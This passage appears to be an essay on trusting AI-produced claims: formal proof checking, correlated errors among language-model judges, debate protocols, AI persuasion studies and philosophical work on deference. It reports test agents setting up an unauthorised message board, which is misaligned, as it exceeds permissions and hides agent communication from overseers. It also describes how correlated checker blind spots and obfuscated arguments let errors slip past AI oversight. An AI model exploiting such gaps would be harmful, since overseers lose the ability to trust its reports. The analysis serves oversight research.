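A reviewer of Chapter 6, which is on a problem in quantum computing, thought that a formula gave the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. The manuscript had a bar over the symbol, meaning "failure", but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped it. The criticism was reasonable for the formula the reviewer saw, but the proof was right on this point, and the project withdrew the criticism after someone looked at the typeset page.

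Later research supports some results without rechecking their proofs. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about grids of points is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). Song has since proved a stronger result, with a factor close to n^(1/8). If Song's proof is valid and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's conclusion is true even if its own proof is flawed. Zhou found another counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which Chapter 4 had refuted, but Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's work supports the claim that the conjecture is false, but not the stronger theorem that OpenAI states.

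All ten results have Lean proofs with no gaps marked `sorry`. But the repository specified Lean 4.32.0, which is older than the kernel repairs of late July, so the files are worth rechecking with a newer kernel.

Earlier, in February, OpenAI tried one of its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by experts in the relevant fields. The attempts had no formal check, and OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the company first thought one attempt was probably correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and the wider community.

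The critics had an advantage there, because the people who wrote the problems had already solved them. A reader of an October manuscript about an open problem has no known solution to compare it with.

### What each person had to go on

Once the Navier–Stokes code was public, mathematicians could run Lean on it and read the formal statement, but most probably did neither. Quanta Magazine reported on the first day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, so many were relying on the news that the check had succeeded. They could also expect a colleague to speak up soon if the formal statement were badly wrong, though this was a weak reason for confidence in the first few days.

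They also had a reason unrelated to Lean. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. A breakdown therefore did not greatly surprise specialists.

A journalist on the press call had only OpenAI's word for the theorem and for the claim that Lean had accepted it. Buckmaster, an obvious person to ask, said he had not seen the proof. Scientific American was fairly careful. It attributed the claim of certification to the company, and added that certification "all but guarantees its correctness". That is reasonable for the formal statement, but a journalist would need a specialist to tell her whether the formal statement matched the famous problem.

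On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics. Such a proof is part of one of the Millennium problems. OpenAI at first kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. The committee later released the Lean code. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the theory is also shown to have further properties. If the post is right, the headlines could be misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors.

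Someone who read about Navier–Stokes in the newspaper was at least two steps further from the proof than the mathematician, because she believed the journalist, who believed OpenAI or a mathematician about what Lean had done. When she read a month later that AI had solved hundreds more problems, she had much the same grounds for believing it. But Lean had accepted a proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem, and three of the new manuscripts depended on a sign error. She could have told the difference only if the article said which results Lean had checked.

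## Whether one AI can check another

Most claims have no formal proof for a proof kernel to check. A diagnosis, a summary of case law and an analysis of sales figures all rest on evidence that somebody has to weigh. When an AI system makes such a claim, the easiest way to check it is to ask a second AI system. The second system's approval is evidence that the claim is true only if that system usually rejects false claims, including the kind the first system tends to make.

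### What a second approval adds

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 claims and 1,000 of them are false. A checker that misses 5% of errors lets 50 of these through. If a second checker also misses 5%, and its misses have nothing to do with the first one's, it lets through only two or three of the 50. Together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of the errors. But suppose the second checker misses 60% of what the first one misses. It then lets through 30 of the 50, and together they miss

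0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

The second pair misses twelve times as many errors as the first. Testing the four checkers separately would show no difference between them, because each misses 5% of errors.

Adding more checkers may hardly help. In the example, perhaps 3% of the errors look right to every checker of this kind, and each checker also misses about 2% of the others at random. One checker would then miss about 5% of the errors and two would miss about 3%, but ten would still miss about 3%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models chains of checkers in a similar way, by giving each error its own chance of getting past a check. The dangerous errors are the ones that the source often makes and the checkers nearly always accept.

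Checkers also reject true claims. If a claim needs approval from two checkers, and each rejects 5% of the 9,000 true claims, together they reject 450 true claims if they make the same mistakes and 900 if their mistakes never overlap. Shared mistakes therefore help someone who mainly wants to keep true claims, but a person deciding what to believe usually cares more about the false claims that get through.

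### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

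This 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the example is how often they are wrong together. The rate of matching wrong answers matters most when a model checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two, because the checker will approve a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges in this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked some of those models' right answers wrong.

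Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, they have gone half the way from 82% to 100%:

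(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refine this with their own measure, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models and found that models became more alike as they became more accurate, again across different developers. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

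Two studies from 2026 express the problem as a number of votes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

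*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Only the last three rows of the table are directly comparable with each other, because they use the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth, in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
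|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72% |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open models, each prompted in 2 ways | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using different companies did not help much, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. With a correlation of 0.56, two checkers that each miss 5% of errors would both miss about 2.9%, so these models would roughly match the pessimistic example at the start of this section. This is only an illustration, because picking the better of two responses is a different task from looking for errors.

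A panel of leading and small models gave more independent evidence, but on these pairs the majority vote of the three leading models was the most accurate. A more varied panel is not necessarily better if some of its judges are much worse. On a second set of pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

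Some results look better. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. It is hard to tell how good this is without knowing how often the models were wrong. If overlap means the share of two models' errors that they have in common, two independent models would overlap by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time, but by less than 3% if each were wrong 5% of the time. In the second case, a 16% overlap would suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

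Consensus can also be useful when errors are partly shared. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model produced twelve candidate answers to each problem, and the final answer was chosen either by agreement between different models or by a single model acting as verifier. On one benchmark, the chosen answer was correct 56.7% of the time with agreement and 30.0% with the single verifier. Voting was less useful in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

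These findings are compatible because a vote can beat a typical checker and still lose to the best one. But people can identify the best checker only by testing the models on questions whose answers they already know.

### Which errors a checker misses

A model is a particularly poor checker of itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and then judge solutions. They measured how much more often a solution was right if the judge had accepted it. Models improved results least when they judged their own solutions and most when they judged solutions from another model family. The benefit was larger in mathematics and logic than elsewhere. Judging their own solutions may help less partly because some models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, which left little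 for a second check to find.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter test, on questions about medical images. The researchers hid which model had written each answer, looked only at wrong answers, and allowed for some models' errors being more convincing than others'. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

When adding a second model improves a review, the switch itself may not be the reason. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The numbers also need confirmation because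 Song had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows where they are, but they are the wrong errors to test a checker on. A checker that is excellent at finding inserted mistakes may be poor at finding the ones a model makes by itself, which were plausible enough for a model similar to the checker to produce.

Checking also gets harder as the model being checked improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check answers to school mathematics problems from different models. It accepted about 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model and about 55% of those from a model nearly thirty times larger. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but it avoided the obvious ones, so a larger share of the rest were hard to spot. In more advanced mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 could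 not identify the errors in the work of stronger models, though all of these models date from 2025.

A checker's miss rate depends on both the checker and the source it checks, so people who replace the source with a better one have to measure the rate again.

### Checking without trusting

For some problems, a checker can be much less capable than its source, though these results might suggest otherwise. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that lets a very simple program check the work of a powerful and untrustworthy one.

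The work is multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. To find an entry of the product A × B, take a row of A and a column of B, multiply their numbers in pairs and add the results. Suppose an AI system claims that the product of A and B is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so C is wrong. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get r, a pair of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives the same answer as multiplying the true product by r, without having to work out that product. It also multiplies C by r, and rejects C if the two answers differ.

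| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Rejected |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Rejected |

Two of the four equally likely pairs expose the error. In general, at least half of the possible toss combinations will, whatever the error and however large the matrices. Suppose a column of C has a wrong entry, and all the coin tosses are fixed except the one for that column. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 adds the column's errors to the difference between the two answers. The difference cannot be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one of them exposes the error.

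A wrong product therefore survives one round with a probability of at most one half, and 20 rounds with a probability of at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. For matrices this small, the test saves nothing. But the ordinary way of multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, and 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million.

The 20 rounds are independent because the checker tosses new coins each time, so the test doesn't rely on 20 checkers having different weaknesses. The source also cannot prepare for the test, as long as it must commit to C before the checker tosses the coins.

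The test works because the right answer has an exact definition, and because each round combines many entries, so one wrong number has a good chance of affecting the result. Most claims lack one or both of these features. No equation exists that a correct account of the causes of a war must satisfy. And in an ordinary argument, a mistake in one step doesn't show up in the others. If one step of a 10,000-step argument is wrong, someone who checks 20 steps at random has a 0.2% chance of finding it. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s how to rewrite any formal proof so that reading a few random places exposes an error with high probability, but this requires a formal proof to start with.

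### Debate between AI systems

An opponent who knows where the mistake is can do better than chance. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based a proposal on this in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who is less capable than either. Suppose one of them, A, presents the argument with 10,000 steps. A divides it into ten parts, and its opponent, B, picks the part that contains the mistake. A then divides that part into ten, and so on. After four rounds, the judge has one step to check. She doesn't have to trust B, because she can see herself whether the step is wrong.

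Irving and his colleagues argued, by analogy with known results about computation, that two perfect debaters could in theory enable a judge who can quickly check only short arguments to decide any question that a computer with moderate memory could settle in unlimited time. They also ran a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of each image recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them.

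B might know that A's conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in "Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem" (2020). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits Barnes with the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes, and A says it is prime. A could divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but B would have to locate a factor to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do this with ordinary computers. B could use Rabin's test to learn that the number is not prime, but not to find its factors. If B guesses, it will probably pick a true claim and lose.

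A may also be unable to identify the false claim. It only has to produce an argument whose mistake is too hard to find. Dividing the question into parts was supposed to help the judge, but here it has hidden the error.

In prover-estimator debate, B can defeat a flawed argument without finding the mistake. A, the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims, and B, the estimator, gives a probability for each. To defend the argument, A then has to show that B's probabilities are wrong. Suppose A makes 100 claims, all of them necessary, and one is false but neither side can tell which. B can give each claim a probability of 99%, and A cannot show that any particular claim should get a higher one. If the claims are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the argument fails.

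The same tactic could defeat an honest argument. If all 100 claims are true, B may still give each a probability of 99%, and A may struggle to prove that one percentage point of doubt is too much. The guarantee therefore applies only to *stable* arguments, meaning those in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts do not much change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with several separate lines of evidence may be stable, but a long argument in which every step must hold is not, and long mathematical proofs are usually of this second kind.

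The protocol also assumes that the honest side has about as much computing power as its opponent, that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly, and that the two sides really compete. The last assumption is not a safe one, since in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing in isolated environments set up an unauthorised message board, where investigators counted about 1,200 agents, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

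Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% after reading one. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so judges could rely on some of the evidence without trusting either debater.

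Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (2024). Judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for an answer assigned at random. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with a debate than alone. Much of the benefit in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from judges learning what was in the story rather than from debaters pointing out bad reasoning. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested the kind of argument Barnes and Christiano described, which is designed to hide its mistake.

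### The charge of circularity

Critics of using AI to check AI also make the more general objection that the justification is circular. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* makes it about programs that detect misinformation. A program's designers must know that it is reliable to know that the claims it has flagged are really misinformation, but they can't know that it is reliable without already knowing that those claims are misinformation. The paper calls this a "vicious justificatory circle".

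Using a second AI system does not break the circle by itself. Return to the pair of checkers that share 60% of their misses, and suppose their owner wants to know how many of the 1,000 errors are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in the next catch have marks. The owner could try the same with errors. Each checker finds 950, and 930 are on both lists. The first checker has therefore found about 98% of what the second found, which suggests that there were

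950 × 950 / 930 ≈ 970

errors in all. Between them, the two lists contain exactly 970, so it looks as if none are left. In fact there are 30, and they are missing from the calculation because neither checker saw them.

Hossain and colleagues found something similar when they reversed the correct answers on some pairs, choosing ones where a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. As they reversed more, the judges' votes became less correlated, and the panel seemed to be worth 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4. But its majority decisions were becoming less reliable, which the researchers could detect only by comparing them with the reference answers.

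The objection is therefore right about a closed system of AI checkers. But as the paper states it, the objection applies only if the designers have no independent access to either the truth of the claims or the reliability of the process, and they often have some. A person can check a sample of the claims directly, a kernel can check a proof, and a forecast can be compared with the weather that followed. A record built from such checks is evidence about the AI system, unlike Roxanne's record of her petrol gauge.

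Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. This is a good way to find shared errors because the sample includes claims that every AI reviewer approved. But it can take a lot of work. In the example, the two checkers approve 30 false claims along with up to 9,000 true ones. An expert who checks 300 approved claims at random has about a 36% chance of finding no errors. She would need to check about 3,000 to find ten.

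A formal rule removes the circularity of one AI checking another only if the rule is correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a program to check certificates for solutions to optimization problems, and first reported certified results for 269 of 289 problems. Another agent later found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the agents repaired it, 188 of the old results passed, and a new run certified 203. None of the rejected results turned out to be false, but their certificates had not justified them. A reader who had taken the first program's approval as independent evidence would still have been relying on an agent's work. Programs written by people need scrutiny too, as shown by the false proof that passed two Lean checkers.

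An outside check on some claims does not support everything a network of AI systems produces, because other claims may be unconnected to the ones checked. For example, if experts audit a medical system's advice only on common illnesses, a second AI system may still approve wrong advice on rare ones because both systems relied on the same mistaken textbook.

Checking human judgement with more human judgement is circular too, and human reviewers share training and prejudices. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most people said. It still suggests that human reviewers are less alike than current models, but also that they are only partly independent of one another.

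Whether one AI can check another affects premise 3, that what a machine does is not checking in the required sense. Someone who accepts that a kernel checks a proof because its verdict depends on the proof can test an AI reviewer the same way, by making a sound step unsound and seeing whether the verdict changes. A working kernel's verdict always changes, but an AI reviewer may miss the error. A reviewer that catches most such errors is checking, as a human referee does, though less reliably than a kernel. One that recognises a familiar conclusion and approves any argument for it has not checked the argument, even if such conclusions are usually true.

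## What an argument is worth to someone who cannot assess it

An AI system can usually give reasons for its verdicts. A reader who can judge those reasons doesn't need to defer, because she can check the claim herself. But suppose a homeowner asks an AI system whether the cracks in her wall are dangerous, and it writes a forty-page structural analysis concluding that the wall is safe. She reads it all and finds it convincing. Because she is not an engineer, a bad analysis might have convinced her just as well. She is still deferring to the system, even if she feels she has worked out the answer herself.

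### When being convinced is evidence

The fact that an argument convinces a reader is evidence for its claim only if she is convinced of true claims more often than false ones. Suppose she gives each of 100 claims a 20% chance of being true, and about 20 are true and 80 are false. If an AI system can produce a convincing argument for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, it will convince her of 18 true claims and 48 false ones. A claim that convinces her then has an 18 in 66 chance of being true, or about 27%. If the system can produce a convincing argument for only 1% of the false claims, that chance rises to about 96%.

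The argument she reads could be the same, word for word, in both cases. The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Here the odds start at 1 to 4, and the ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 90 in the second. A Lean proof has a very high ratio even for someone who cannot read it, because the kernel hardly ever accepts a proof of a false statement. An essay on the causes of a war has a much lower ratio.

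The better an arguer is at defending false claims, the less she learns from being convinced. If a very skilled arguer convinces people like her of 99% of true claims and 97% of false ones, being convinced should raise her confidence from 20% to only 20.3%. If the arguer fails to convince her, her confidence should fall to about 8%, because failures are three times as common with false claims.

A skilled arguer might still defend only the conclusions it has reached by careful work. Suppose a system's verdicts are right 95% of the time, and it then writes a convincing argument for each one. The reader has good reason to believe the verdicts, but the arguments add nothing to it, because the wrong verdicts come with convincing arguments too. If somebody told the system which side to defend, the side it defends is no evidence either. She can sometimes find out how little an argument is worth by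 asking the system to argue the opposite and seeing whether that convinces her as well.

She can't easily estimate the likelihood ratio from experience, because she remembers the convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong but still counts as right any whose errors she never discovered.

### An experiment on persuasion

Real AI systems already persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing, though they are not yet perfect persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for the stance, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control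 group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

The human persuaders included debaters who had competed at world championships, and bonuses of £1,000 were on offer. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved participants about 14 points further towards the stance than the control conversations did. The debaters did worse, even after the researchers gave them a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said.

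| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think this volume of information explains most of the AI's advantage. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p over the control group, and an AI system raised it by about 21p.

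The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

We cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from these results, because most policy stances are not simply true or false and the researchers chose what the AI would argue for. But if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, being persuaded by a claim is weak evidence that it is true. The feeling of having learned a lot is especially weak evidence, since a persuader can produce it by saying more.

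The experiments also show that AI systems cannot convince every person of every claim. Of the participants who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI and the rest did not. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A reader who cannot judge a whole argument may still be able to catch false claims in it. If 7 of its 37 factual claims are false and she looks up five at random, she has about a 67% chance of finding at least one false one. Looking up claims does not help when the facts are all correct but do not support the conclusion.

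### Refusing to be convinced

Someone who knows that bad arguments convince her may decide to stop listening to arguments. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right until he read the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another, for example by explaining Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis or of a change in the Earth's orbit.

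This was a good test of his judgement, because a reader convinced by five incompatible theories can know that at least four of them are false without knowing any ancient history. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about the subject and should accept what professors of archaeology say. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

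Refusing to listen to arguments one cannot assess shuts out true arguments as well as false ones. "Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI" (Costello et al., 2024) reported that talking to an AI system weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. Anyone who had refused to listen would have kept the false belief. But "Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies" (Costello et al., 2026) reported that AI can also lead people into such beliefs, and there the same refusal would have protected them.

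Alexander accepts much of the objection. He notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds strange, and that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. He also limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

Within those limits, the policy seems sensible for one person but bad if everyone follows it. De Branges's proof became accepted mathematics only because some people read it despite his record. Alexander goes further than his reasoning allows when he says he would not admit even the slightest possibility that the argument was right. If he gave the conclusion a 5% chance before hearing a worthless argument, he should still give it 5% afterwards.

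### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A reader who cannot judge an argument may still be able to judge its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. Goldman uses such cases to argue against Hardwig's view that a layperson's trust in experts is blind. For a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, he lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

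Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use this evidence as Goldman hopes. For example, Goldman thinks a novice may be able to tell which expert answers objections better, but Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will look better than a genuine expert who lacks debating skills. This kind of evidence is least useful when the expert is an AI, because a system that answers every objection in under a second, with 300 words of facts, will look like a better debater than almost anyone.

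Agreement among experts is useful if the other experts have looked into the question for themselves, but Levy points out that outsiders can seldom tell how much experts in a field depend on one another. Agreement from other AI systems is weak support because they tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement from human experts is better support if they have examined the claim and not just the AI's answer.

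Goldman holds that an expert who would agree with a colleague no matter what the colleague said adds no support to the colleague's opinion. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this is not true in general. It could fail, for example, when the follower chose carefully whom to follow. If a hospital tests several diagnostic systems, adopts one and then accepts all its diagnoses, the hospital's choice is evidence that the system is good, even though the hospital's agreement with a particular diagnosis is no extra evidence about that patient's illness.

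Appraisals help less with AI systems than with people. A doctor who passed her exams can usually notice when a patient is confused, even though no exam tested that, but a program that passes the same exams may not be able to. The useful appraisals test the current version of a system on a particular kind of question.

An AI system has no fees to earn or career to protect, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts in its favour. But the company that runs it has interests, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. Users often cannot see the company's instructions to its model. The homeowner should at least find out whether the system that called her wall safe belongs to the firm that built the wall.

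Track records lose the least value as evidence, though they have the limits of any record of claims that people could check. Levy's main objection, that people can use such evidence only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, also applies least to them. An engineer's appraisal of an AI system will not reassure someone who thinks engineers are corrupt, but she can see for herself whether it rained when a program said it would.

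### Text that no author has asserted

Goldman's evidence concerns experts who assert things. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus recalls that when Wikipedia was new, people asked whether they could believe an article without knowing its author. With a chatbot, he says, people must decide whether to believe a claim that no author has asserted. Some of the ordinary ways of judging an unknown source then don't work.

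Style is one sign that a writer knows a subject. People who can write like physicists usually know some physics, because they learned the language and the subject together. A chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not what it writes is true. Magnus attributes this to chatbots modeling only language and not the world. That is disputed, but his point about style holds even if his explanation is wrong.

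Readers also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, believe it about the rest. This normally works because it would be a coincidence if a person's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. In 2023 Magnus found that ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but be completely wrong about a closely related, obscure thesis. Newer systems make fewer mistakes like this, but a reader who has seen only good answers is also less likely to expect a bad one.

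A human author usually shows whether she is asserting something or only guessing. Magnus thinks a chatbot's confident or timid wording has no such meaning. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, want systems to signal when an answer is uncertain or outside what they can do reliably. Such signals can be informative even if the system has no beliefs, as long as they accompany a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 92% chance of being right, and a hesitant one only 36%.

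### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even if the homeowner has established that the system is more reliable about walls than she is, she still has to decide what to do with her own reasons for thinking the wall unsafe. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's idea about authority, holds that an authority's verdict should replace the layperson's own reasons rather than add to them. The argument is that if the authority is right more often than the layperson, any compromise between their views risks making the layperson wrong more often than deferring would.

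Suppose the system is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions like this one, she is right about 70%, and their errors are independent. She will be right 95% of the time if she always accepts its answer, but only 82.5% of the time if she prefers her own in half of their disagreements.

But she can weigh her own reasons without overruling the system. When she and the system disagree, it is right about 89% of the time, and when they agree, about 98%. If she weighs the evidence correctly, she will therefore accept the system's answer every time, just as she would if she let it replace her reasons. She will be less sure of the answer when they disagree, which is useful if being wrong could bring down a wall. The argument for replacement therefore shows only that she shouldn't weigh badly, though that may be a good reason for replacement if most people give their own opinions too much weight.

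Replacement is more attractive when the system has already considered the layperson's reasons. If the homeowner told the system about the cracks and it took them into account in its verdict, she would count them twice by weighing them against that verdict.

Lange prefers weighing. He worries that an AI system's good record will make users assume it has considered everything, and that they will have nothing to fall back on if they give up their own reasons for a verdict that comes without any. In his version, a user should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

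- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Otherwise she defers. In everyday cases, Lange's rule and Zagzebski's will therefore usually lead to the same belief.

They may differ when a layperson notices what looks like a mistake. Some mistakes take no expertise to notice. Magnus, for example, asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis and got the answer that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone who has read the thesis's name can see is wrong.

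Suppose the homeowner notices that on page 20 of the forty pages, the system divides by a quantity where she expected it to multiply. She also notices that on page 3 it gives the height of the wall as three metres, but she has measured it at six.

The first is weak evidence, because correct engineering often looks wrong to people who are not engineers. If she would find something like it in 50% of analyses with a right conclusion and 60% of those with a wrong one, her confidence should fall from 95% to 94%. The wrong height is stronger evidence, because she can judge it as well as anyone. If such a mistake occurs in 1% of analyses with a right conclusion and 30% of those with a wrong one, her confidence should fall from 95% to about 39%.

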